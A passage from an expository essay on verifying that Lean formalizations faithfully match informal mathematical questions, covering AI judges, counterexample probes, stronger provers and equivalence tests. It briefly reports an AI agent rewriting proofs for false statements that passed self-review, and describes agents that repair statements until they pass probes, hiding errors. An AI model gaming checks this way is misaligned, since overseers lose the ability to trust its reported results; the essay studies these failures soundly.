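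One of their theorems bounds the effect of adding a check. Suppose that for a fraction w of problems the existing system returns a wrong formalization that passes all its checks, and for a fraction c it returns a correct one. The new check misses a fraction m of those wrong outputs and rejects a fraction f of those correct ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new fraction of wrong outputs lies between m·w and w + c·f.

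The lower limit holds because any wrong output that the new check misses still gets through. The upper limit allows for the new check rejecting a correct draft and the system then returning a wrong one. If w = 10%, c = 80%, m = 70% and f = 5%, the result lies between 7 and 14 percent, so an extra check could do harm. A related theorem shows that the system can replace a correct first draft with a wrong one only if some check rejects the first, since otherwise it returns that draft unchanged.

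The bounds are only as informative as the error rates, which varied widely. The judge that compares individual statements with their source missed an estimated 73.3 percent of unfaithful ones on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, but 9.8 percent on miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Both estimates are weighted and come from only 25 hand-annotated drafts per collection. Without the weights, the ProofNet figure is 46 percent. My guess is that textbook exercises depend more on the pages around them, which would fit the FaithAlign results, but the samples are too small to settle it. The judge was also a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. Even so, revision raised the share of correct formalizations in the annotated samples from 52 to 60 percent on ProofNet and from 60 to 76 percent on miniF2F, and it made no correct draft incorrect in either.

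Working without a reference answer still requires people to set the standard, though they no longer have to judge every statement. Xu and colleagues had to compare the judges with human annotation to learn the rates m and f, and they stress that these rates must be measured on the kind of problem at hand. They also caution that an output can pass every check and still have the wrong meaning.

FaithAlign likewise measures agreement with its annotators. That is reasonable for a test, but training a checker on such labels would reward it for predicting what annotators mark, and so push it towards modelling the annotators. Annotators also make mistakes. Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook uses **F** for either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's original formal version of one result from the book covered only the complex case. Experts who later revised ProofNet judged that version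 unfaithful and corrected it. A checker trained to agree with the original collection would have learned to accept the error.

### Whether mathematical papers already contain a human model

A checker may still learn about people even if nobody trains it on human verdicts. Kumar and Garrabrant point out in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even abstract puzzles carry information about their makers. If so, a checker that learns its conventions from mathematical papers will take in a great deal of such information. The papers are data, not a model, so what matters is how much a system has to learn about people to read them well.

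One answer is that a system must learn a lot about people to read mathematics well. Papers are a record of human behaviour, in which mathematicians try to convince referees, explain why a problem is interesting and skip what they expect readers to find obvious. A system trained to predict such text will do better if it learns what mathematicians find interesting, obvious and convincing. It would then have a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition. On this view, reading may well be enough to judge fidelity, but a system that reads well enough is no longer a science-only AI.

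The other answer is that the amount and kind of information matter. Kumar and Garrabrant write of "at least a little information", and they are largely concerned with how far a system's outputs depend on the same human judgement that people will use to audit them. Knowing that *positif* includes zero would hardly help a system win over a referee. A dictionary also records how people behave, but we wouldn't call it a psychological model of them.

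I find the second answer more convincing for conventions and the first more convincing for authors. Developers could act on this difference by keeping definitions, theorems and proofs in the training data and removing introductions, acknowledgements and historical remarks. But the removed passages often show what an author intended. Burr's remark in support of the harder version of problem 124, for instance, comes from a summary, not a theorem. A system trained on the filtered papers might therefore be good at looking up what "positive" means but poor at noticing that Erdős had left something out. Testing such a system on FaithAlign, with the context supplied, would show whether it could at least look up such meanings.

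## The case that mathematics alone can settle it

A system trained only on definitions, theorems and proofs could check a formal statement without comparing it with any text, by proving results from the statement's definitions and seeing whether they agree with established mathematics. People who think mathematics alone can settle fidelity argue that a wrong definition has wrong consequences, and that a strong enough prover will find them without knowing who wrote the definition or why.

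### How consequences expose a wrong definition

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a toy example. Suppose a library defines `IsPrime(p)` to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. Lean will accept a proof that every such p leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and that theorem doesn't reveal that 2 and 3 are missing. But a system that then tries to prove a more basic theorem, that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, will find it false, because 2 has none under this definition. Guu nevertheless concludes that expert communities must judge what definitions mean.

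Known examples can expose a mistake in the same way. The liquid tensor experiment, a Lean project completed in 2022, verified a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem's conclusion is that certain groups, written Ext, are zero, and its statement depends on several thousand definitions. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, point out that malicious contributors could have defined Ext to be zero everywhere, making the theorem trivial. So the project also contains a proof that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) ℤ/n, the group of remainders on division by n. For n = 2 that group has two elements, so Ext is not always zero.

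Commelin and Topaz call this abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. If a formal object behaves like the familiar one in enough ways, it is probably the same object. Sometimes a proof can give a stronger guarantee. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes a proof that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field without gaps, and that any other such field is isomorphic to them in exactly one way. A wrong definition might agree with the real numbers on any finite list of examples, but it could not pass this test.

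A definition can also be so loose that everything satisfies it, or so strict that nothing does. Popov and Rastelli (2026), in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean*, describe a library of 3.8 million lines about a kind of algebra that comes from physics. They think the real risk in such a project is "a true theorem about the wrong object". They prove that a whole family of these algebras is rigid, meaning roughly that no small change turns one into a different algebra. They also prove that another algebra is not rigid, so not every algebra satisfies their definition of rigidity. After a report from an outside reviewer, they listed the types that the library proves empty and flagged 97 declarations with hypotheses that mention one of these types, none of which was a headline result.

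### The classification of finite simple groups

The best example for this position is the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing any two in a row has the same result as one of the 24, and each has an inverse. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. By this theorem, every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

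The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

According to Buzzard's Xena post, the statement alone requires a file that imports more than 250,000 lines of code. The file is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write. About 5,600 of the imported lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

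Reading might not have helped much anyway, because a faulty definition can look as normal as the correct one. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Buzzard expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define, since they all have short presentations, but expected proofs about those definitions to be much harder. A presentation lists some generators and the equations they satisfy, and one wrong exponent in those equations can collapse the group to a single element.

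The proof is good evidence because of the theorem's form. *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the theorem in Lean, without a proof, years before Axiom proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of the four kinds, so any finite simple group missing from the list would be a counterexample.

Suppose, for instance, that the definition labelled Co₁ actually describes Co₀, a group that Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, carefully distinguishes from Co₁. Co₀ is the full symmetry group of the Leech lattice, a very regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions. Treating each symmetry and its negative as the same gives Co₁. Co₀ has twice as many elements and is not simple. If it replaced Co₁, the real Co₁ would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof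 of it would compile. Axiom's proof rules out every mistake of this kind, even if nobody has read the definitions.

It does not rule out mistakes that make the list too long. If the first entry were "cyclic groups" instead of "cyclic groups of prime order", the theorem would be weaker but still true. Swapping the labels of two sporadic groups would leave the same groups on the list. Some omissions are harmless too, because the families overlap. A list that started the alternating groups at six symbols would omit the one on five, but the same group normally appears among the groups of Lie type as PSL₂(4). Starting at eight symbols would also omit the group on seven, which appears nowhere else, so the theorem would be false.

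The most damaging mistake would be a definition of "Lie type" so loose that it covered every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial. The length of Axiom's proof is limited evidence against this. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) explains that the formalization follows the original human proof, so it could be very long even if a short proof existed. A failed search for a short proof would be better evidence.

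To check separately that the list isn't too long, one can prove that each group on it is simple and has the right number of elements. Höhn has done this for eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. If the classification is true, two numbers are enough to identify any finite simple group. The first is the number of elements, which is enough by itself except for two groups with 20,160 elements each and pairs from two of the infinite families. The second is the number of different kinds of involution (element of order two), which separates these exceptions. For example, one of the groups with 20,160 elements has two kinds and the other has one. But these proofs use definitions written by Höhn, so somebody would have to repeat them for the definitions in Tau Ceti or prove that both sets of definitions give the same groups.

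Popov and Rastelli proved that the Monster, the largest sporadic group, as defined in Axiom's library, is isomorphic to the symmetry group of the moonshine module, an infinite-dimensional algebra. This is a further check on the definition, since a wrong one would be unlikely to pass by accident. It also supports the classification statement, provided that the statement's own definition of the Monster gives the same group.

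Formalization also turned up mistakes in the published arguments. Axiom reports that most were minor, such as typos, table errors and dropped hypotheses, but 34 deviations from the published record were noteworthy. Here the argument from consequences has an advantage over reading, because a reader checking the formal version against the paper would accept an exact copy of a faulty table.

### Why most conjectures are harder to check

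An open conjecture has no proof to serve as evidence that its formal statement is faithful. Buzzard's contrasting example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A proposed Lean statement of it for *Formal Conjectures* relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Even a proof would usually be weaker evidence that a formal statement is faithful than it is for the classification. Most theorems say that all objects of some kind have some property. If a formalization covers fewer objects or uses a weaker property, the theorem is still true. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem with "n is at least 4" in place of "n is at least 3" is true, and a proof of it would not show that the case n = 3 was missing.

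A system could still test the definitions behind an open conjecture by trying to prove special cases. Solomon Lefschetz proved one case of the Hodge conjecture in the 1920s, so that case should follow from the Lean definitions. If the system disproved it, the definitions would have to be wrong. Failing to find a proof would be inconclusive, because the prover might be too weak.

### The argument from difficulty

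Difficulty is another clue. If a single Lean tactic settles the formal version of a question that has been open for decades, the formal version is probably unfaithful.

This clue can be strong for open problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of their formal statements are misformalizations, and that a quick automatic search settles half of those and one in a thousand of the faithful statements. Then about 98 percent of the statements it settles are misformalizations. For textbook exercises, where the search might settle 30 percent of the faithful statements, the figure is only 16 percent. The clue also gets weaker as provers improve. If the search could settle 10 percent of the faithful statements of open problems, the figure for them would fall from 98 percent to 36 percent.

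The effort of finding a proof matters more here than its length. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A single tactic can check this equation, so a rule that rejected every statement with a short proof or disproof would have rejected a faithful formalization of Euler's conjecture.

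This calculation treats open problems differently from exercises because people are known to have tried and failed to solve the open problems. Staying open for decades is evidence that a problem is mathematically difficult only if enough capable people worked on it. Erdős problem 124 may have stayed open for lack of attention, in which case the easy proof did not show that the formal statement was wrong.

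A science-only AI could still use the clue if developers labelled each question as open or solved, perhaps with a date and a rough measure of how many people had worked on it. The AI would then depend on information about people as well as mathematics, but it would not need a model of humans.

### Two natural versions of one question

The hardest objection is that a statement can be true, deep and well connected to the rest of mathematics without being the one people asked about.

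Suppose someone asks how many different necklaces one can make from n beads, each black or white. Two necklaces are clearly the same if rotating one gives the other. The question leaves open whether they are also the same if they match only after flipping one over.

| Number of beads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rotations count | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
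| Rotations and flips count | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 18 |

The two versions agree up to five beads. They disagree at six, because the pattern black, black, white, black, white, white can be turned into its mirror image by a flip but not by rotation alone.

Neither version is vacuous or contradictory. Both belong to a well-developed theory of symmetry, and Burnside's lemma gives a formula for each. Lean would accept a proof that the answer for six beads is 14 under one definition and a proof that it is 13 under the other. In combinatorics "necklace" usually means that only rotations count, so a checker that followed the field's conventions would choose 14. A jeweller who asked the question would probably want 13, since anyone can turn a necklace over.

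A system that used only mathematics could find both versions, prove that they first differ at six beads, and reduce the ambiguity to a choice between 13 and 14, but it would have no basis for choosing.

In research mathematics, one name can also refer to several statements. Guu's Lean theorem `moonshineConjecture` identifies the moonshine module's symmetry group with the Monster and the sizes of the module's layers with the coefficients of a classical function, j − 744. Popov and Rastelli use the name "moonshine conjecture" for a different statement, which they prove: the function attached to each symmetry of the module has a special property called genus zero. John Conway and Simon Norton's original conjecture also specified, in a table, which group of transformations goes with each function, and Popov and Rastelli have not yet formalized that part. All three statements are true and deep,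 and Guu is open about which one the Lean theorem proves, as Popov and Rastelli are about theirs. Someone who asks whether "the moonshine conjecture" has a Lean proof could mean any of them.

Defenders of the mathematics-only view can reply that people could supply the expected theorems and examples as data. For example, someone asking about necklaces could add that the answer for six beads should be 13. A science-only AI could then reject the wrong version by calculation, without modelling the person who supplied that answer.

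But whoever writes down 13 has already decided what the question means. Commelin and Topaz describe their own tests as "a curated selection of examples and lemmas", which readers compare with their mental models of the mathematics. The person choosing the examples has to know which ones matter. Someone who had not thought about flips might supply only the values up to five beads, and both versions would pass.

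This reply is much weaker for established definitions than for the top line of a new question. A system can test a definition of "prime" against every theorem about primes in Mathlib, and nobody has to choose those theorems with the new question in mind. For the top line of an open question, only a few special cases are available as known results to test against. Tests for that line have to come from someone who knows what the question was, even if the AI that runs them has no information about that person.

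## How many wrong statements can be caught without the informal question

Some tests of a formal statement, such as searching for a counterexample or for contradictory hypotheses, need no information about the informal question. In the largest trial so far, these tests caught fewer than one in ten misformalizations. They should have caught most of them if mathematics alone could settle whether a statement is faithful. Weak tools account for some of the misses, but better tools could not eliminate them all.

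### The probes, on one short theorem

Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, call such tests probes. One of their examples concerns Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 is 0:

`∀ (n m : ℕ), m ≤ n → n - m + m = n`

It means that if m is at most n, then subtracting m from n and adding it back gives n.

One probe searches for a counterexample to the statement. Here it finds none, because the statement is true. If a translator had left out the hypothesis m ≤ n, random testing would soon try n = 0 and m = 1, which gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 1 instead of 0.

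Another probe replaces the conclusion with `False`, which can be proved only if the hypotheses contradict each other. The new statement means that m ≤ n never holds. It has no proof, since n = m = 0 satisfies the hypothesis, so the original theorem is not vacuous. If the hypotheses were n < 3 and 5 < n, an automatic prover would find the contradiction at once.

The tool also removes each hypothesis in turn. It replays the original proof on the shortened statement, runs nine automatic provers, tries to prove the negation and tests random values. Without m ≤ n, the original proof and all nine provers fail, and n = 0, m = 1 is a counterexample, so the theorem needs its hypothesis. If the original proof had still worked, the hypothesis would have been unnecessary, perhaps because the translator added a condition that was not in the question. A reviewer can also weaken a hypothesis. If the translator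 had written m < n, changing it to m ≤ n would leave the theorem true, which would show that the translator's version covered fewer cases than it could.

The last probe, which *Beyond LLM Judge* includes, tries to prove the statement by trivial methods. A single call to `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, proves the example, but this is not suspicious because nobody expected the example to be hard.

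None of this shows whether m ≤ n belongs in the theorem. If the question was about all the integers, where n − m + m = n needs no hypothesis, this Lean statement is a misformalization, even though it passes the search for a counterexample, the `False` test and the removal of hypotheses.

### What the probes found in 1,527 statements

Che and colleagues ran the first three probes on 1,527 Lean statements that already had labels. AI models had written 1,321 of them as formalizations of textbook exercises, and one annotator had labelled these in two passes. Another 149 were graduate-level statements from *Beyond Compilation*, an audit by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026). Three reviewers had scored each of these from 0 to 10, and a statement counted as faithful if its mean score was at least 8 and unfaithful if it was at most 5. The other 57 were synthetic, and each unfaithful one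 contained a known kind of fault.

Precision is the share of flagged statements that really are unfaithful. Recall is the share of unfaithful statements that the test flags.

| What counts as a flag | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses | 47 | 2 | 0.96 | 5% |
| Broad: also a removable hypothesis | 85 | 10 | 0.88 | 8% |

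These rates imply that about 920 of the 1,527 statements were unfaithful, so even the broad reading missed nearly 850.

The strict flags are very reliable. They consist of 41 counterexamples, all confirmed by the kernel, and six sets of contradictory hypotheses. The annotator accepted only two of the flagged statements, and those two labels are probably wrong. Both statements formalize an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook, which asks for a proof that n divides (n − 1)! whenever n is neither prime nor 4. They allow n = 0, but Lean then computes 0 − 1 as 0 and 0! as 1, and 0 does not divide 1. The collection's own reference version excludes n = 0.

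A removable hypothesis is much weaker evidence. Of the 38 statements flagged only on that ground, eight were faithful, since textbooks often include conditions that a theorem does not need. In a library with few mistakes, most flags from the broad reading would be false alarms. If 5 percent of 10,000 statements were unfaithful and the same rates applied, it would flag about 40 unfaithful statements and 160 faithful ones.

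Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that their automatic checkers rarely proved that a statement was defective. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings about roughly 10,000 benchmark problems, counting different versions of a collection separately. Only 398 of these warnings came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous.

Che and colleagues interpret their recall as a measure of "how much unfaithfulness is visible in the statement alone". They write that the remaining misformalizations are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, for instance because a quantifier is in the wrong place or the domain is not the intended one, and that only the informal text reveals this. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The probes used random testing and simple provers, and a typical probe took a third of a second. Such a quick search can fail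 to detect that a statement is false, so some of the 850 missed statements are probably false.

### What stronger provers could add

An, Min and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the limit in *Ground False*. They audited 367 formalizations in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, and judged 204 of them unfaithful. Of these, 104 are mathematically false. A perfect prover could expose that 51 percent by refuting them, and perhaps a few more by showing that they are vacuous. Che and colleagues tested different formalizations, but much of the gap between 5 and 51 percent probably comes from weak search.

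A better search already catches many of the wrong statements. The numerical check in *Beyond LLM Judge* turns a Lean statement into calculations and compares the results at sample points. It flagged 85 of the same 204 wrong statements (42 percent) and no faithful ones. The check is not purely mathematical, since its cost records list 3,961 paid API calls, presumably to a language model, for 1,539 statements. A science-only AI would have to do the work of those calls itself.

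Provers can now also decide most statements at this level. In *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries to prove the negation of a suspicious statement and, in parallel, to build a counterexample. It counts the statement as false only if Lean accepts one of the two. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university competition, and refuted two more, leaving one undecided. Of 48 theorems from recent research papers, it proved 34 and refuted two. So the 51 percent may be achievable for exercises, but research statements remain harder to decide.

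Strong provers matter most when finding a counterexample takes some invention. *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI prover, discusses a Lean version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which concerns spaces that resemble the four-dimensional sphere. The version in *Formal Conjectures* omitted the condition that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. A later correction added the condition and a Lean counterexample to the old statement. Random testing with small numbers would not have produced this counterexample. But a prover given only the old statement could not tell whether it had found a translation error or refuted a famous conjecture, because it would also need the topologists' convention that manifolds are Hausdorff.

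The previous section had two questions about necklaces, one with flips and one without. The same Lean statement is faithful to one question and not to the other. A test that receives only the statement must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, no matter which prover it uses.

The ProofNet labels show which errors fall beyond this limit. Of the 204 unfaithful statements, 75 are stronger than the exercise, 55 are weaker, and 64 neither imply it nor follow from it. In the other ten, the exercise itself is ambiguous or wrong. A weaker version of a true exercise is also true, so it has no counterexample. The probes therefore mostly catch statements that claim too much, and they miss weaker ones unless these are vacuous or contain a superfluous hypothesis.

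A prover can prove a statement that claims too little, and people can mistake the proof for the solution of a hard problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that repairing defective statements can raise or lower the number that provers solve. Two provers solved none of 20 statements with certified defects, but after repairs one solved three and the other solved two. Provers solved fewer of ProofNet's weakened statements after those were repaired.

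### Errors that readers miss

The Fresnel formula from the first section shows how a reader can overlook a contradiction. The original text lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of increasing absolute value, and gives formulas for their approximate positions. The Lean version in *Beyond LLM Judge* assumed a list that contains every such zero in order of increasing real part.

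No such list exists. The formulas give a hundredth zero near 20 + 0.07i, and later zeros lie even closer to the real axis. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero of C(z) gives another zero, so there is also one near 0.07 + 20i, and swapping the parts of later zeros gives zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Whichever zero comes first in the list, some other zero has a smaller real part and so cannot appear after it.

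The model that compared the English back-translation with the source passed the statement, as did every other AI judge in the comparison. They could have detected that "real part" had replaced "absolute value", but the change looks harmless. Recognizing that it ruins the statement takes some knowledge of where the zeros lie.

The check that exposed the fault took a finished proof of the theorem, replaced the conclusion with a meaningless one and found that the proof still compiled. This is close to the `False` probe, except that it starts from a proof that a capable prover had already found. Without a proof, the check has much less information to use. In a test with 20 planted sets of impossible hypotheses, it flagged none, while the translation into English exposed all 20.

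Readers can also miss a fault that the text and the Lean statement share. One item from the *Beyond Compilation* collection states that if f has a power series on the unit disk and f(0) ≠ 0, then there is a constant C such that, for every m, the sum of the first m + 1 terms of the series for f(z)/f(0) differs from 1 by at most C|z|^(m+1). For f(z) = e^z and m = 1, the difference is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, which exceeds C|z|² when z is nonzero and close enough to 0. The Lean version copies the text exactly, so the AI judges called it faithful, and only the numerical check caught the fault.

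The claim would be true with f(z)/f(0) in place of the 1, which is probably what the writer meant. Fidelity depends on the intended question, so the numerical check was right and the judges were wrong.

Mathematical checks add most to reading-based ones for shared faults of this kind. Among the statements from this collection labelled correct, the reading-based checks in *Beyond LLM Judge* led experts to 15 translation errors and 12 errors in the source. Adding the numerical and vacuity checks raised the totals to 18 translation errors and 43 source errors.

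For ordinary translation errors, the probes add little. Che and colleagues gave the informal texts to a language model, which flagged 87 percent of the unfaithful statements, more than ten times as many as the probes. The model agreed with 40 of the probes' 47 strict flags, and letting those flags overrule it changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. The probes flag few statements, but their flags are more reliable. Among the graduate-level statements, the model flagged 78, 40 of them correctly, while the broad probes flagged eight, seven of them correctly.

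### Failures in a logic textbook

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) covers a project in which AI agents and human experts turned a textbook by Jean Gallier into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. The paper reports 13 classes of faithfulness failure, all from work that the project had committed and later reverted, and describes five of them. The last column below compares these with what the probes can detect.

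| Class | What goes wrong | Visible from the statement alone? |
|---|---|---|
| L12, unwritten invariant | The statement admits objects for which the claim fails | Yes, any such object is a counterexample |
| L4, trivial existential | The statement asks only for some object with a property that always holds | Partly, as a suspiciously easy proof |
| L1, existential in place of a witness | "Some object exists" replaces the particular object in the book | Usually not, because the weaker claim is true |
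| L8, path-disconnected Hintikka set | A set of formulas apparently loses its link to the path in a proof tree that should produce it | Probably not |
| L13, silent strengthening | An added hypothesis narrows the book's claim | Not if the theorem needs some such hypothesis |

A fault in a definition may become visible only later. Gallier's rule for proving that every x has a property P starts from P(y) and requires y to be arbitrary, so no assumption may mention y. This condition comes at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty rule because a definition is neither true nor false. But the rule leads from the assumption "y is even" to "every x is even", so a theorem stating that the rules derive only valid conclusions would be false.

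The agents did not trace the problem to the rule. One kept failing at a later proof and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, until a human expert found the missing condition. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept rewriting its proofs until a human built counterexamples. A prover that routinely tries to refute what it cannot prove, as Maestro does, might have found these faults without human help.

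Silent strengthening is harder to catch because it can begin as a repair. Suppose an agent learns that n − m + m = n is false for some natural numbers and adds the hypothesis m = 0. The new theorem is true, its hypothesis is satisfiable, and removing the hypothesis brings back the counterexample, so the probe reports that the theorem needs it. An agent that keeps repairing a statement until it passes the probes can therefore replace an error they detect with one they miss. Feng, Pu and colleagues guard against this with a check in the opposite direction and a comparison with the textbook. A good prover could work out that m ≤ n is the weakest condition under which the equation holds, but not whether the original question was about natural numbers.

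## Comparing rival formalizations of the same question

Another approach is to have several systems formalize the question independently, then try to prove their versions equivalent or find a concrete case where they differ. On the necklace question, for instance, versions that treat flips differently would first give different answers at six beads.

When independent systems formalize the same question and their versions agree, that is evidence of fidelity, because the systems should rarely make the same mistake. Disagreement means at least one version is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Comparing the versions is mathematics, so a science-only AI could do it, although each system would still have to interpret the question before formalizing it.

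Independent formalizations of the same text often disagree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had AI models formalize the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One model wrote a specification and another wrote a program that had to match it. With the same model in both roles, the specification and program agreed on 59.3 percent of the usable documents, while the strongest pair agreed on only 34.4 percent. Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design, since one prompt asked for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent.

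Agreement is also easy to produce by accident. When Maji gave both models the same list of extracted facts, verification succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, because both models were working from the same interpretation of each document. In a later run, one program passed only because it called the specification it was supposed to match.

### The equivalence trap

The obvious way to compare two formal statements P and Q is to prove that each implies the other. But if Q already has a proof, that proof also establishes that P implies Q, without using P.

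Any two statements that have been proved are logically equivalent, even if they have nothing to do with each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational", both theorems in Mathlib. To show that the first implies the second, one assumes that 5 is prime, never uses the assumption, and cites Mathlib's theorem about √2. The other direction works the same way, and Lean accepts both proofs. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Fermat's Last Theorem, now that it has a Lean proof, is equivalent in this sense to 1 + 1 = 2.

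Any two true statements are equivalent, and so are any two false ones, since a false statement implies anything. Once a prover has proved or disproved both formalizations, checking plain equivalence shows only whether they have the same truth value.

While two formalizations are both open, a proof that one implies the other has to use the first, because a proof of "P implies Q" that ignored P would itself prove Q, and nobody has such a proof. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. One form says that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes, and another says that every whole number greater than 5 is a sum of three. Assume the second form, and let n be an even number greater than 2. Then n + 2 is a sum of three primes, and one of them must be 2, because three odd numbers have an odd sum. Removing that 2 leaves n as a sum of two primes. Conversely, subtracting 2 from an even number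 greater than 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number greater than 2, which is a sum of two primes by the first form. Each direction relies on the form it assumes, and would still do so if somebody proved the conjecture. It therefore makes sense to compare rival formalizations before trying to prove any of them, and to keep the proof of equivalence.

### Tests that restrict the proof

Most tests in use try to avoid this problem by limiting how the prover may get from one statement to the other. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, which allows only a fixed set of tactics. One of them searches the library, and when that search succeeds, BEq+ checks that the proof uses the other statement. BEq+ still accepted 94 to 96 percent of the 50 pairs of unrelated true statements that Yu and colleagues built. It did much better on 2,236 ordinary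 pairs that annotators had labelled inequivalent, accepting two with its default tactics. Using a language model as the prover made the test less accurate because the model was better at finding proofs, but BEq+ still accepted only 16 of those pairs, under 1 percent.

*AIProver* (2026) adds a preliminary check of whether automation can prove either statement alone. If it can, both directions of the equivalence count as failed, unless the library search proved them by using the other statement. *ProofBridge* (2025) permits a different set of tactics and notes that the meaning of "equivalent" depends on which tactics are permitted.

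SemantEq defines equivalence in advance by allowing four kinds of proof step: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and weakening a statement, for instance by dropping part of its conclusion. Two statements match only if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other, and a program checks the finished proof for this. Li and colleagues (not the group behind Maestro) let a language model write the proofs. Under two of four prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The program rejected all of these proofs, and under the best prompt it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. The perfect score on the 104 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because these pairs were originally labelled "equivalent" and most were reviewed and relabelled after SemantEq's own tools had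 failed to match them, though a person made every final decision.

Yu and colleagues instead compare hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions, under a single matching of the variables. Their test accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but it also rejected about 32 percent of 787 pairs that reviewers considered the same claim. The two forms of Goldbach's conjecture would fail the test, because 4 satisfies "even and greater than 2" but not "greater than 5". Someone asking Goldbach's question would presumably accept either form.

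Comparing definitions is often safer than comparing theorems. A definition of "prime" is neither true nor false, so a proof that two definitions pick out the same numbers is informative. The faulty definition that required p to be greater than 3 would fail this comparison because it excludes 2. Feng, Pu and colleagues compare definitions by having Lean expand and compute both as far as possible, then checking that the results are identical. Under this strict test, 1 + 1 = 2 matches 2 = 2, but x + y = z does not match y + x = z.

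Checking equivalence in Lean can also reveal that an AI judge is inconsistent. For ten pairs of statements in *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 accepted one statement and rejected the other, and Lean proved nine of the pairs equivalent by direct comparison. The statements in one pair were identical word for word but received grades of 10 and 2.

### Comparing consequences

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second complete formalization. A language model reads the informal question and writes probes, which are smaller statements that a faithful version should imply or be implied by, along with some for which the implication should fail. Lean then spends up to 30 seconds per probe checking whether the implication holds. The method caught 89.6 percent of statements with deliberately introduced faults and wrongly flagged 3 percent of faithful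 ones. An AI judge caught 63.3 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

Their definition of fidelity nevertheless accepts some unfaithful statements. It counts a statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly every version that competent mathematicians would accept. One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum: some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. A misformalization swaps the quantifiers, so that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivial, since x can be y. Both versions have proofs, so they are provably equivalent, and the definition counts the trivial one as faithful.

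The method can separate rival formalizations only because of its 30-second limit. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63 percent of the false alarms on AI-written statements to incomplete proof search and suggest using stronger provers. These would remove those false alarms but would also prove more probes without using the candidate statement.

### Two artificial languages for one specification

Program specifications largely avoid this problem because they have inputs and outputs. A specification allows some input–output pairs and forbids others, so two specifications are equivalent only if they allow exactly the same pairs. This makes them useful for studying whether agreement between formalizations is meaningful. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studies this question.

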